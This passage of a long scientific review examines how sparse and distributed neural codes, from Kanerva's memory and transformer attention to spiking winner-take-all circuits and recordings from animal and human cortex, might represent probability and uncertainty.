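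The order of the cells ranks hypotheses when each cell stands for a single hypothesis, as with Rinkus's target cells, which are supposed to fire from the most to the least likely. In a distributed code, the order instead gives the cells unequal weights when a reader compares the activity with each stored item. Suppose the fox's code is the order 3-2-4 and the cat's is 4-2-3, with *k* at 0.5. An unordered code could not separate the two, because they use the same cells, but the dot products of the ordered vectors do.

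| Current firing order | Match with fox | Match with cat |
|---|---|---|
| 3-2-4 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 3-4-2 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 4-3-2 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 4-2-3 | 0.75 | 1.31 |

The orders in the middle rows favour one animal less strongly than the stored orders do, so they could express a weaker preference. But the size of the effect depends on *k*. *Rank-Order N-of-M Codes for Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bose, 2026) uses a *k* of 0.99. At that value, reversing the order of 11 cells still leaves a 99.8% match with the original, so a reader that relies on dot products would barely distinguish one order from another.

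Bose's experiments support this for noisy cues. A memory with rank-order codes and its own learning rule recalled all of 20 stored patterns at a noise level of 0.2, while a conventional binary memory recalled 39%. When Bose gave both codes the same learning rule, they scored 93% and 92%. The difference was statistically significant at only one of the seven noise levels, so most of the benefit had come from the learning rule.

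Nobody in this line of work uses the code to represent a posterior. Bose et al. decode each output by picking the stored symbol it matches best. Furber et al. regard it as a strength that the recalled pattern can be less noisy than the cue, but this cleanup may also remove the intermediate orders that could have represented uncertainty.

### Sparse distributed memory

Kanerva's sparse distributed memory (1988) keeps the alternatives in its storage locations and combines them only when a cue arrives. Each location has a binary address of *N* bits, and the memory is sparse in that it has only a small random sample of the 2ᴺ possible locations. To write an item, the memory adds the item's content to counters at every location whose address differs from the item's in at most *D* bits. To read, it adds up the counters at every location within *D* bits of the cue. An item whose address is closer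 to the cue contributes more to the total because more of the locations that hold it are within *D* bits of the cue.

Abbott, Hamrick and Griffiths (2013), in *Approximating Bayesian inference with a sparse distributed memory system*, show that this can approximate a statistical method called importance sampling. The method estimates an average under a distribution that is hard to sample from by drawing from an easier one and weighting each draw to correct for the difference. If the draws $h_k$ come from the prior, the correct weight is the likelihood of the data *d*:

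$$E[f(h) \mid d] \approx \alpha(d) \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(h_k)\, p(d \mid h_k)$$

Here *f* is whatever the observer wants to average, and α(*d*) rescales the total. The items stored in the memory act as the draws, since common events get stored more often than rare ones. Each item's content is a value of *f*, and the reading rule sets its weight.

If the keeper's memory held 60 cats, 30 hares and 10 foxes, and the reading rule weighted each animal by its likelihood of having a reddish coat (0.3, 0.1 and 0.9), the totals would be 18, 3 and 9. These totals are proportional to the correct posterior. The repeated entries supply the prior, which they could not do under Sparsey's basic learning rule.

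The output of a sparse distributed memory depends on the content stored with each item. If the content is a label with one position per animal, the average content is the posterior. If it is a picture, the average is a blend of cat, fox and hare, and it may be impossible to recover the proportions. The memory therefore returns only expected values under the posterior, as a distributed distributional code (DDC) does.

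The equivalence holds on average in the limit where the memory has every possible location, and only if the reading rule is proportional to the likelihood. In that limit the standard memory reads only from exact matches, which makes it useless for noisy cues. Abbott and colleagues therefore allow different radii for reading and writing, or let the modeller choose the reading rule. They measure the error for a realistic number of locations in two tests, but give no bound on it.

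In the first test, the memory had to restore capital letters, each described by 14 binary features, after two features had flipped. The researchers stored 1,000 letters drawn according to their frequency in English and correlated the output with the exact posterior mean. With all 16,384 locations and a writing radius of zero, the correlation was 0.96. A radius of zero worked badly with fewer locations, because a letter's exact address was usually missing. With a radius of 2, the correlation stayed near 0.88 even with 2,048 locations, and with a radius of 3 it was about 0.79. A larger radius makes the memory robust to missing locations but blurs the likelihood.

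The second test concerned inductive reasoning, such as judging which other animals can catch a disease that cats, dogs and horses can catch. Each hypothesis was a set of animals out of ten. The memory again approximated the Bayesian answers, and matched them when it had all 1,024 locations. But Abbott and colleagues had multiplied its reading rule by the Bayesian likelihood, so the test shows only that the memory can average correctly over stored hypotheses when given the right weights. They leave open whether the standard reading rule could find those weights if the data were suitably encoded.

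### Attention as a memory lookup

Attention, the operation that moves information between token positions in a transformer, has a similar structure. Each token has a key vector and a value vector. Attention compares the current position's query vector with every available key and returns a weighted average of the values. The weights add up to one, and each is proportional to $e^{\beta\, \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}}$, where **q** is the query and **k** is the corresponding key.

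*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) treats keys as the addresses of stored items, values as their contents and the query as the cue. In Kanerva's memory, an item's weight is the number of possible locations within *D* bits of both the item and the cue. The paper shows that this number falls almost exponentially as the distance between the item and the cue grows, which gives approximately the same weights as attention.

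The approximation requires queries and keys of length one, which standard transformers only partly ensure, and the modeller must fit β to the chosen radius. The match is good only for items near the cue, because an item more than 2*D* bits away has a weight of exactly zero in Kanerva's memory but a small positive weight in attention. If the memory has only a sample of the locations, that sample must also cover the region where the items lie.

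Bricken and Pehlevan tested whether trained networks meet these conditions by examining a transformer variant that normalises its queries and keys. On five translation tasks, its attention heads learned values of β between about 10 and 25. These values are among those that correspond to good settings of Kanerva's memory, some of which favour capacity and others tolerance of noisy cues. They found broadly similar results for the language model GPT-2, though they had to infer its effective β. They calculated the good settings for random patterns, but learned keys are not random.

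The attention weights have the same exponential form as the rule that converts code overlaps into probabilities. If the query were a noisy copy of one of the keys, with equal priors and a log likelihood that rose by β for each unit of the dot product, the weights would be the posterior over which key it came from. The resemblance to Kanerva's memory does not guarantee that a trained network's queries and keys meet these conditions. As in that memory, the output is an average of contents, so the next layer does not receive the weights themselves.

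Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that multiple attention heads help keep alternatives separate. If A is followed by B half the time and by Z the other half, one head could retrieve B and another Z. They also warn against judging a value vector's influence by its attention weight alone. In the GPT-2 models they examined, many value vectors with tiny weights were long enough to dominate the weighted sum.

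### Winner-take-all circuits as samplers

Even a circuit in which only one neuron fires at a time can represent a posterior, if chance decides which neuron fires and the neurons' probabilities of firing match the posterior. *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Nessler, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2013) describes how this could happen in a group of neurons that share a common inhibitory signal.

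In their model, each neuron represents one possible cause of the input, and its firing rate grows exponentially with its membrane potential. The potential is the sum of the neuron's own excitability $b_k$ and the weights $w_{ki}$ of its active inputs $y_i$, minus the inhibition. When the circuit produces a spike, the probability that it comes from neuron *k* is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\,b_k + \sum_i w_{ki} y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,b_j + \sum_i w_{ji} y_i}}$$

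The inhibition cancels out of $P(k)$ because it lowers all the potentials equally. It controls how often the circuit fires but not which neuron fires. If the excitability is the log prior of the cause and the weights add up to the log likelihood of the input, $P(k)$ is the posterior. For the keeper's glimpse, the cat neuron's potential before inhibition would be log 0.6 + log 0.3, or −1.71, compared with −2.41 for the fox and −3.51 for the hare. The cat neuron would then fire next with probability 0.6.

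Nessler and colleagues also showed how the circuit could learn these values. After a neuron fires, its synapses from recently active inputs strengthen and the others weaken. The gain shrinks as a synapse gets stronger, at a rate that makes each weight settle at the log probability that its input is active when the neuron fires. A similar rule adjusts the excitabilities. The two rules together approximate expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm for finding hidden causes in data.

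In one simulation, four neurons received images from four hidden sources, each a cloud of pixels around a different centre. The sources occurred with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After 500 seconds of unlabelled input, each neuron had specialised in one source, and the neurons' excitabilities reflected how common the sources were. Where two clouds overlapped, the neuron for the more common source won more often, as Bayes' rule requires.

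Each winner is a single sample from the posterior, so a reader has to count spikes to recover the probabilities, as with other sampling codes. *Winner-Take-All as Basic Probabilistic Inference Unit of Neuronal Circuits* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) suggests counting over a few hundred milliseconds. Unlike the units in Sparsey's modules, the neurons in this circuit win in proportion to posterior probability. But each cause has its own neuron, so the circuit as it stands uses a localist code.

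Later models combine many such circuits into a distributed code. In *Distributed Bayesian Computation and Self-Organized Learning in Sheets of Spiking Neurons* (Bill, Buesing and colleagues, 2015), neurons inhibit their neighbours and excite some more distant cells. Each local group represents an explanation for part of the input, and the long-range connections encode which explanations go together. When an input fits two incompatible interpretations, the whole network switches back and forth between them, and the time it spends in each reflects that interpretation's probability. *STDP Installs in Winner-Take-All Circuits an Online Approximation to Hidden Markov Model* uses excitatory connections within a circuit to model sequences, so that earlier winners influence which cause the circuit is likely to represent next.

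Yu and colleagues instead use connected circuits to carry out mean-field inference, which approximates a joint distribution by treating its variables as independent. Each neuron's firing rate is proportional to the approximate probability that a particular variable has a particular value. In a test with three variables of five values each, the rates closely matched the exact probabilities.

Rates of this kind don't capture dependencies between variables. Suppose the animal is equally likely to be a cat by the gate or a fox by the hedge. A circuit for the species and another for the place would each show an even split, as they would if all four combinations were equally likely. The network of Bill and colleagues would distinguish these cases, because in the first it would visit "cat, gate" and "fox, hedge" but rarely the other two combinations.

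Connections that support one interpretation can also suppress competing ones. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Spiking representation learning for associative memories*, built a network of competing modules in which a unit's rate represents the probability that its feature is present and its spikes are random draws at that rate. Recurrent connections made the network better at restoring distorted digits. The researchers also wanted these connections to produce pattern rivalry, in which the network receives two conflicting cues and one of them wins. Such a network is useful for reaching a decision, but once it has settled, a reader can no longer tell how closely matched the two cues were.

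### The most probable explanation

"Sparse coding" often refers to a more specific theory, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to explain the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex. They treated an image **I** as a sum of features $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ with intensities $a_i$, plus noise, and assumed that most intensities are zero or close to it. The standard method finds the intensities that minimise

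$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|\mathbf{I} - \sum_i a_i \boldsymbol{\phi}_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the negative log likelihood for noise of variance σ², and the second is the negative log of the sparse prior, apart from constants. The minimum is therefore the single most probable explanation of the image. The resulting graded activity represents how strong each feature is, not how sure the observer should be that it is there.

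Suppose there is one feature of length one whose intensity cannot be negative, and let *x* be the dot product of the image with the feature. The most probable intensity is *x* − λσ², or zero if that is negative. With λ at 1, a strong signal in heavy noise (*x* = 3, σ² = 1) and a weaker signal in light noise (*x* = 2.2, σ² = 0.2) both give an intensity of 2, so the neuron responds identically, even though the posterior has a standard deviation of nearly 1 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

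Encoding only the most probable explanation also discards the alternatives. If an image contains either a short edge or a shadow, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the edge unit is active and the shadow unit is silent, just as they would be if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

The loss comes from the method of inference rather than the model of images. Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed that neural variability consists of samples from the posterior, and this proposal applies to the same kind of model. A sampling network would activate the edge in 55% of its samples and the shadow in 45%, and almost never both. In the one-feature example, the feature's activity would vary about twice as much in heavy noise as in light noise. Each sample is still sparse, so sparseness alone is not enough to tell whether a population represents one explanation or a distribution over many.

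### Both or either

When the codes for a cat and a fox are active together, they could mean that both animals are in the garden, or that there is one animal and the observer doesn't know which it is. The difference matters when more evidence arrives, because a clear view of the cat rules out the fox only if there is one animal.

Superimposed binary codes don't distinguish several objects that are all present from alternatives of which only one will occur. Földiák's ghost items arise in the first case and Numenta's predictions are an example of the second, but the same operation produces both patterns. A mixture in Sparsey is similarly ambiguous. Nessler's circuit avoids the problem by assuming that every input has exactly one cause, so it can't represent a cat and a fox together. Networks that sample several features at once can separate the cases through timing, because features that are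 both present appear in the same samples, while alternatives appear in different ones. A reader that averages the activity over time can lose this information.

Sahani and Dayan (2003), in *Doubly Distributional Population Codes*, argued that the few earlier proposals for encoding uncertainty had "fatally conflated" it with multiplicity, the presence of several stimuli at once. In their scheme, each hypothesis describes a whole scene, including everything present and how much of it, so a scene with two animals is one hypothesis. Uncertainty is a probability distribution over such scenes. Haefner and colleagues count the proposal as an early DDC, in which each neuron's encoding function is a nonlinear function of the whole scene.

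The nonlinearity is essential. For example, two neurons might each receive one unit of input from a cat and one from a fox. The first neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, is 10 times its input, and the second's is 10 times the square of its input.

| Belief about the garden | Average input | First neuron (linear) | Second neuron (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are certainly there | 2 | 20 | 40 |
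| Exactly one is there, with even odds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Each is there with probability one half, independently | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Both or neither, with even odds | 1 | 10 | 20 |

Each animal has a probability of one half in the last three beliefs, so the linear neuron gives the same response to all three, as would separate linear neurons for the cat and the fox. The second neuron distinguishes them because squaring the input makes its response depend on how often the animals occur together. A population needs many different nonlinear functions to do this for realistic scenes.

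A sparse binary code could use the same idea by including cells that respond only to combinations, such as a cat together with a fox. A reader could infer how probable the combination is from the fraction of samples in which such a cell is active, or from the fraction of a group of such cells that are active at once. One cell at one moment could not convey this probability, because it is only on or off.

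## What do recordings from brains show?

To test any of these codes, an experimenter needs an independent estimate of the subject's uncertainty. Nobody can observe a posterior directly, so researchers estimate the uncertainty from the stimulus (a fainter image should leave more doubt) or from behaviour (an unsure subject gives more variable answers). In the correlational approach, one of two that Walker and colleagues describe, researchers look anywhere in the brain for activity that rises or falls with this estimate, and assume little about the code. Vilares and colleagues asked people to locate the centre of a cloud of dots, and found more activity in early visual cortex when the dots were more scattered. But scattered dots also stimulate more of the visual field, which could explain the extra activity.

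In the code-driven approach, researchers first model how neurons respond to each stimulus. They then use Bayes' rule to turn the activity on each trial into a distribution over stimuli, and check whether its width agrees with the independent estimate of uncertainty. Geurts and colleagues did this with brain scans of people who were judging the orientation of faint gratings. People reported being less certain when the decoded distribution was wider. This result is harder to explain away, but it depends on the researchers' model of the responses and doesn't show how the brain itself reads them.

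### Likelihoods decoded from monkey cortex

A stricter test uses a task in which the right decision depends on uncertainty. In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (Walker, Cotton and colleagues, 2020), two monkeys learned to sort gratings into two categories that had the same average orientation, but orientations varied much more in one than in the other. If the standard deviations are 3 and 15 degrees, an observer who sees the orientation exactly should choose the narrower category whenever the grating is within 5.5 degrees of the average. If the observer's measurements have a standard error of 10 degrees, the cutoff should widen to 13.4 degrees.

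In one study, researchers recorded from monkeys' V1 while varying the contrast of the stimulus, and trained an artificial neural network to convert each trial's activity into a likelihood function over orientation. The wider this function, the greater the uncertainty. A model that used the width on each trial predicted the monkeys' choices better than one that assumed a fixed width for each contrast. Swapping the shapes of the functions between trials with matching stimuli made the predictions worse. V1 activity therefore contains information about uncertainty that the stimulus alone doesn't provide, and this information is related to the monkeys' choices.

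The cause of the relation is less clear, since a lapse of attention could both broaden the likelihood in V1 and disrupt a later stage of the decision. Research on single neurons has the same problem with choice probability, which measures how closely a sensory neuron's response follows the animal's reports from trial to trial. *Reassessing Choice Probability* (Pletenev, Born and colleagues, 2026) combined 150 estimates from 59 macaque studies and confirmed that choice probability is higher for neurons more sensitive to the stimulus, but it describes the measure's usefulness as still debated. The two-category experiment also doesn't establish that V1 has a linear PPC, because the decoder was a nonlinear network.

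### Two peaks in human visual cortex

A fast-moving object leaves a blurred streak that shows the line of its motion but not its direction along that line, so the hen-keeper who sees a streak by the hedge can't tell from it whether the animal ran left or right. Chetverikov and Jehee (2023), in *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, reasoned that an observer who combines streaks with noisy velocity signals should sometimes have a posterior with two peaks, a large one at the true direction and a smaller one at the opposite direction.

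In one study, 18 people in a scanner watched dots move in one direction for 1.5 seconds and then reported the direction. Each person completed at least 700 trials. A decoder fitted to five visual areas produced two-peaked distributions on 52% of trials, and the average distribution had two peaks for 16 of the 18 people. The positions of both peaks also predicted errors. When the smaller peak lay clockwise of the exact opposite direction, people's answers tended to be clockwise of the true direction. This relation was reversed in simulations of observers who ignored the streaks left by the moving dots.

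The task was easy, with an average error of about 6 degrees, so the answers showed little sign of a second peak. In a harder version outside the scanner, only 18% of the dots moved together. The average error rose to 41 degrees, and many answers clustered around the opposite direction.

These results show that cortical activity can reflect a more complicated distribution than a best guess with an error bar. But noise from the scanner adds uncertainty and can produce a second peak in the decoded distribution, so the neurons' own posterior may not have had two peaks on 52% of trials. The results are also compatible with several codes. The simplest PPC encodes a distribution with only one peak, but a linear PPC that includes orientation-tuned neurons could encode one with two, since these neurons respond to motion both ways along their preferred line. Each unit of the scan (a voxel) was about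 2 millimetres across, large enough to contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the scan cannot identify the active cells and therefore cannot distinguish a sparse code from a dense one.

### Does variability track uncertainty?

If activity consists of samples from a posterior, it should vary less when the evidence improves. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* tests this with a model whose parameters come mostly from the statistics of natural images, with only three fitted to recordings. As the model predicts, membrane potentials in the V1 of anaesthetised cats varied less after a stimulus appeared, and less at high contrast than at low. This was true even for gratings that a cell did not prefer. Changing a grating's orientation strongly affected a cell's average response but only mildly affected its variability, which fits the theory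 because rotating a grating doesn't make it less clear. Spike counts from awake macaques followed a similar pattern. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, also found support for probabilistic inference in macaque V1.

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, proposed a different measure. In their model, a neuron's average response is multiplied by a gain that drifts over time, and Poisson noise is added on top. If the average count is μ and the gain has a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$ around 1, then

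$$\text{variance} = \mu + \sigma_G^2\,\mu^2, \qquad \text{Fano factor} = 1 + \sigma_G^2\,\mu$$

The researchers showed macaques gratings and made the orientation less certain by lowering the contrast or mixing in more orientations. Both changes increased gain variability in V1 and V2, and the median correlation between a neuron's gain variability and the uncertainty was 0.49. The Fano factor had no consistent relation to uncertainty, because a drop in firing can hide a rise in gain variability. By the formula, a neuron that fires 40 spikes with a $\sigma_G$ of 0.1 and one that fires 10 spikes with a $\sigma_G$ of 0.2 both have a Fano factor of 1.4. The studies of sampling had avoided this problem by comparing Fano factors at matched firing rates.

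Gain variability also seems to depend on what the neurons represent. V2 neurons are selective for visual textures, such as those of water or flowers, while V1 neurons are not. Images of unstructured noise increased gain variability in V2 but not in V1.

The effects of contrast and mixing do not require samples. Hénaff and colleagues reproduced them with divisive normalisation in which the dividing signal is noisy. A weaker stimulus makes this signal smaller, so the same noise changes the gain more. They also inferred orientation uncertainty from the neurons' responses, but did not test whether the animal's decisions followed it. Lower contrast also reduced average firing, as a PPC predicts, so changing contrast is a poor way to tell the theories apart. The gain drifts too slowly for a decoder to estimate its variability from one neuron during a brief glimpse, but in simulations a decoder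 could estimate it by comparing many neurons at once.

### Three codes compared in the hippocampus

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when a rat is in particular locations. As the rat runs, these cells fire in rapid sequences that trace a path from slightly behind it to ahead of it, one sequence for each cycle of the theta rhythm (6 to 10 cycles per second). The rat's future position is less certain than its present one, so uncertainty should rise within each cycle. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* (Ujfalussy and Orbán, 2022) used this expected rise in uncertainty to compare three probabilistic codes with one that represents only the most likely path.

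They analysed earlier recordings from four rats searching for food in an arena 2 metres square. Each of the eight sessions included 68 to 242 cells that were probably excitatory. To learn what each code predicts, they first simulated 200 place cells and a rat that had to infer its position. Their "product" code is a form of probabilistic population code (PPC).

| Code | Predicted change as uncertainty rises within a cycle | Change in the recordings |
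|---|---|---|
| Product | Firing falls to about a third | Firing was highest near the end |
| DDC | The decoded distribution becomes slightly wider | No consistent change |
| Most likely path only | Differences between successive cycles grow more slowly than decoding errors | They grew faster |
| Sampling | Differences between successive cycles grow faster than decoding errors | They grew faster in all eight sessions |

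The results favour sampling, in which each cycle represents one possible path. In seven of the sessions, successive paths also tended to alternate between the two sides of the rat's actual route. This alternation would make sampling more efficient, because samples cover a distribution sooner when consecutive ones differ.

The evidence against the product code is stronger than the evidence against the DDC, because firing changed in the opposite direction to the product code's prediction, whereas the DDC predicted only a small effect. Position decoding was also imprecise, with an error of at least 16 to 30 centimetres in each 20-millisecond window, while a typical path was about 20 centimetres long.

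Sampling also requires that more probable paths be represented more often, which is harder to establish. Ujfalussy and Orbán note that in mazes with two options, theta sequences represent both equally often and do not predict the rat's choice. In the open arena, they found no consistent difference between random foraging and searching for a known goal. The sequences may therefore represent the possible paths without weighting them by probability. Another brain area could then reject unsuitable paths.

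The test of the DDC also applies to sparse codes. If the hippocampus represented several future positions by activating part of each position's code, cells with widely separated place fields would fire together more often late in the cycle. This should widen the decoded distribution, as a DDC would, but the recordings don't show this widening.

### Probabilities that a straight line misses

The studies described so far concern uncertainty about a stimulus or a position, but Foucault, Bounmy and colleagues (2025) studied how people represent the probability of the next event, in *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain*. Twenty-six people watched sequences of 420 gratings, each tilted one of two ways. The probability of each tilt changed abruptly at unpredictable times. Participants tracked this probability and, about every 22 gratings, reported their estimate and their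 confidence in it.

The researchers related high-resolution brain scans to the estimates of an ideal observer. When they assumed that a voxel's activity changes linearly with probability, they found no representation of probability anywhere in cortex. When they allowed each voxel almost any tuning curve, built by adding up ten narrow bell-shaped functions, they found a representation of probability in prefrontal and parietal areas. About 84% of the tuning curves peaked away from the ends of the probability range, and 42% had several peaks. For confidence, however, they found a representation in essentially the same regions whether they used linear or flexible curves.

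A linear readout from many voxels together may still work even though a straight line fails for each voxel alone. Suppose there are five units, each active over a different fifth of the probability range. If all probabilities are equally common, the middle unit's activity has no correlation with probability. But a decoder that gives the five units weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 recovers the probability to within 0.1. Training matters more than it would for a unit whose activity rises steadily, because a decoder trained only on probabilities below 0.6 would not learn the right weights for the last two units. In the five regions where decoding worked best, Foucault and colleagues found no sign that neighbouring ranges of probability evoked more similar patterns than distant ones, which is consistent with such a code.

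The same study also tested a model in which each voxel's activity depends on the entire posterior over the hidden probability, as in a DDC, but it fitted less well than models that used only the estimated probability or confidence. This is evidence against a full posterior encoded in that form, though averaging across the neurons in a voxel could hide such a code. The ideal observer was also an imperfect substitute for the participants, since its probability estimates correlated well with theirs (0.79) but its confidence did not (0.16). In parietal and precentral areas, some of the apparent probability signal may have reflected entropy, which is the same for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

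Brain activity does seem to rise steadily with other probabilities. Singletary, Gottlieb and Horga (2024), in *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability*, gave 23 people the prior probability that they were in a portrait gallery or a landscape gallery, plus one picture as evidence, and asked for the posterior. People gave both the prior and the evidence too little weight. If the prior was 70% and the evidence alone implied 80%, Bayes' rule gives 90%, but people's average weights imply about 78%. Activity in one region at the back of the left hemisphere rose with each person's own answer, and depended separately on the prior and the likelihood.

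The two findings may be compatible. Foucault and colleagues speculate that rising codes suit quantities that call for action when they are high, such as reward or surprise. In their task, however, neither tilt mattered more than the other. The search methods also differed. Singletary and colleagues looked for regions where activity increased with the posterior, so they would have missed a region whose voxels each preferred a different range of values.

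### How sparse is cortex, and what do shared cells mean?

Ordinary electrodes tend to overestimate the proportion of cells that are active, because they detect a cell only when it fires. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse representation of sounds in the unanesthetized auditory cortex*, avoided this problem by attaching a glass electrode to each cell they recorded, whether or not it was active. In awake rats, sounds typically drove fewer than 5% of neurons above 20 spikes per second at any instant. In Rinkus's hypothetical macrocolumn, 70 of 1,400 cells, or 5%, are active. But the rats' firing rates varied continuously from nearly zero to more than 50 spikes per second, which does not suggest units that are simply on or off.

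Activity is sparser still in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to locate the source of epileptic seizures, and researchers have used them to find "concept cells" that respond to a particular person or place in many different pictures. *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimated that a given picture activates around 0.5% of the neurons. If someone can recognise 10,000 things, an average cell would respond to about 50 of them, so the code is sparse but not localist.

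*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web in the human brain* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) compared the responses of concept cells with patients' own ratings of how closely items were associated, and with how often the items appeared together on the web. When a cell responded to more than one item, the items were usually related. *When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) modelled how sharing cells between concepts affects recall. In the model, each concept is stored in an assembly of cells, and two assemblies must share a minimum fraction of their cells for recall of one concept to trigger recall of the other. Above a maximum fraction, the network can no longer recall either concept on its own.

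The recordings suggest that associated concepts share a few per cent of their cells, far less than the 75% and 50% of stored codes that were active in Rinkus's main simulation. A small overlap could still be informative in a large population. If each assembly has 5,000 cells out of a million, two unrelated assemblies share about 25 cells by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, while two associated assemblies that share 4% of their cells have 200 in common.

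The overlap could therefore rank concepts by how closely they are associated, but not by how likely they are. The keeper closely associates a fox with a hen-house, but a glimpse of a fox is not even weak evidence that the object is a hen-house. These associations are long-lasting and, like the overlaps between Sparsey's stored codes, don't depend on how clear the glimpse is.

### Competing hypotheses at the same time

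Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025), in *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, recorded from mice that had to keep two possible locations in mind. MIT's *How the brain distinguishes between ambiguous hypotheses* (2025) describes the task. A round arena had 16 openings in its wall and contained two identical dots of light. The reward was behind the opening next to the counterclockwise dot. A mouse could see a dot only from close by and never saw both at once, so after finding one, it had to remember the dot's location and work out which of the two it had seen.

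While the mouse lacked enough information to tell where it was, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, had distinct patterns of activity that appeared to correspond to different hypotheses about its location. Once it had enough information, the activity settled into the pattern for the correct hypothesis. The patterns also contained the information the mouse needed to interpret the next dot.

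This is evidence that cortex can keep alternatives available until later input resolves the ambiguity, as Rinkus's simulation with ambiguous sequences does. But individual neurons responded to combinations of hypothesis, location and sensory input, so the patterns were not simply the codes of two stored places added together. The task also didn't vary the odds of the two hypotheses in graded steps, so we can't tell from this experiment whether activity would differ between odds of 60:40 and 90:10.

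An older experiment comes closer to testing whether the brain mixes stored codes. In *Theta-paced flickering between place-cell maps in the hippocampus* (2011), Jezek, Henriksen and colleagues trained rats in two environments with different lighting, then switched instantly from one lighting to the other. The network of place cells in hippocampal area CA3 briefly flickered between its maps of the two environments, often replacing one complete set of active cells with the other from one theta cycle to the next, instead of blending the maps gradually. If the hippocampus represents the odds of each environment here, it probably does so by how often each map appears, as in a sampling code, rather than by the fraction of each map active at one moment.

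### The recording that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the active fraction of a stored assembly tracks the posterior probability of its item. The human scans cannot identify assemblies, the studies of V1 measured orientation instead of stored items, and the studies of concept cells measured association instead of uncertainty. Jezek and colleagues identified two stored sets of cells but had no independent estimate of the posterior.

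A direct test would start by teaching a mouse at least three pictures, so that there are at least two runners-up to rank, and finding the cells that respond to clear views of each picture. The experimenter would then show the mouse morphs between the pictures and reward it for choosing the picture that generated each morph. Because each morph has only one correct answer, activity in several assemblies could not mean that several objects are present. The most informative morphs would have the same best match but different second choices, like the keeper's posteriors of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

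Changing the morph alone would not be enough, because similarity, likelihood and posterior probability would all change together. Two further manipulations would separate them.

| Manipulation | If active fractions follow similarity | If they follow likelihood | If they follow the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph the image towards one picture | That picture's fraction rises | It rises | It rises |
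| Make the view noisier, with the morph unchanged | Little change on average | The fractions move closer together | They move towards the priors |
| Show one picture more often during training | No change | No change | Its fraction rises |

The experimenter would also need to record many cells. If each picture activates 5% of cells, a sample of 2,000 includes about 100 from each assembly, enough to measure an active fraction on a single trial with a standard error of about 0.05. A sample of 200 includes only ten, and the standard error rises to about 0.15. If each picture activates 0.5% of cells, as estimated for the human medial temporal lobe, a sample of 200 would include only one from each assembly.

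Recordings also need to be fast enough to distinguish two assemblies that are half active at the same time from two that alternate every theta cycle. Calcium imaging can record thousands of cells at once in a mouse, but the signal from each spike lasts for hundreds of milliseconds, so alternating assemblies would look as if both were half active. Electrodes are fast enough to tell the difference but usually sample fewer cells. The best recording would use many high-density probes and count the active members of each assembly within a single gamma cycle.

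If the fractions did track the posterior, the experimenter could activate a few extra cells from one assembly without changing the picture shown. The mouse should then choose that assembly's picture more often, with the largest increase on trials where that picture was already a close second.

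## If a posterior can be decoded, does the network represent it?

An experimenter who trains an artificial network can choose the process that generates its inputs and calculate the true posterior on every trial. This makes artificial networks good for studying whether a layer has computed the posterior that can be decoded from its activity.

### Networks that learned to weigh evidence

In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (2017), Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma trained ordinary networks on nine tasks based on perception experiments, such as combining cues and searching for a target among distractors. The inputs came from simulated neurons with Poisson noise. The gain of each input population varied from trial to trial, making its input more or less reliable. The networks were given the correct answer as feedback rather than a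 probability.

With 200 hidden units, the networks came close to the best possible performance. They also worked at reliabilities that were not in the training data. One network was trained on only 50 examples, all with two equally reliable cues. When one cue's gain was up to five times the other's, the network still shifted its weighting towards the more reliable cue, and its overall error was about 11% above the optimum.

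Minimising squared error requires a network to output only the posterior's mean. To find out whether the hidden layer also contained the posterior's width, Orhan and Ma trained a network on two cues and froze its hidden layer. They then connected that layer to a larger network with a third input population and trained the remaining connections to combine all three cues.

Suppose the hen-keeper's first two cues place the animal at 18 degrees, and the snap of a twig then places it at 30 degrees with a variance of 0.8. The best combined estimate is 24 degrees if the first estimate also has a variance of 0.8, but 27.6 degrees if its variance is 3.2. A layer that kept only the first estimate, without its variance, could not support both answers. The enlarged networks performed almost optimally, so Orhan and Ma concluded that the frozen layers had largely preserved the width of the posterior.

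In several tasks, the sparsity of the hidden activity encoded the width of the posterior. More reliable input silenced some hidden units and made the others respond more strongly, so the average response hardly changed. In tasks where the correct output depends strongly on the gain, such as judging whether two cues have the same cause, the average response encoded uncertainty instead. Changing the readout so that the output was divided by the total hidden activity also switched the encoding from sparsity to the average response. A k-winners-take-all rule would have made the sparsity-based code impossible, because it fixes the number of active units.

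### A layer that copies its input

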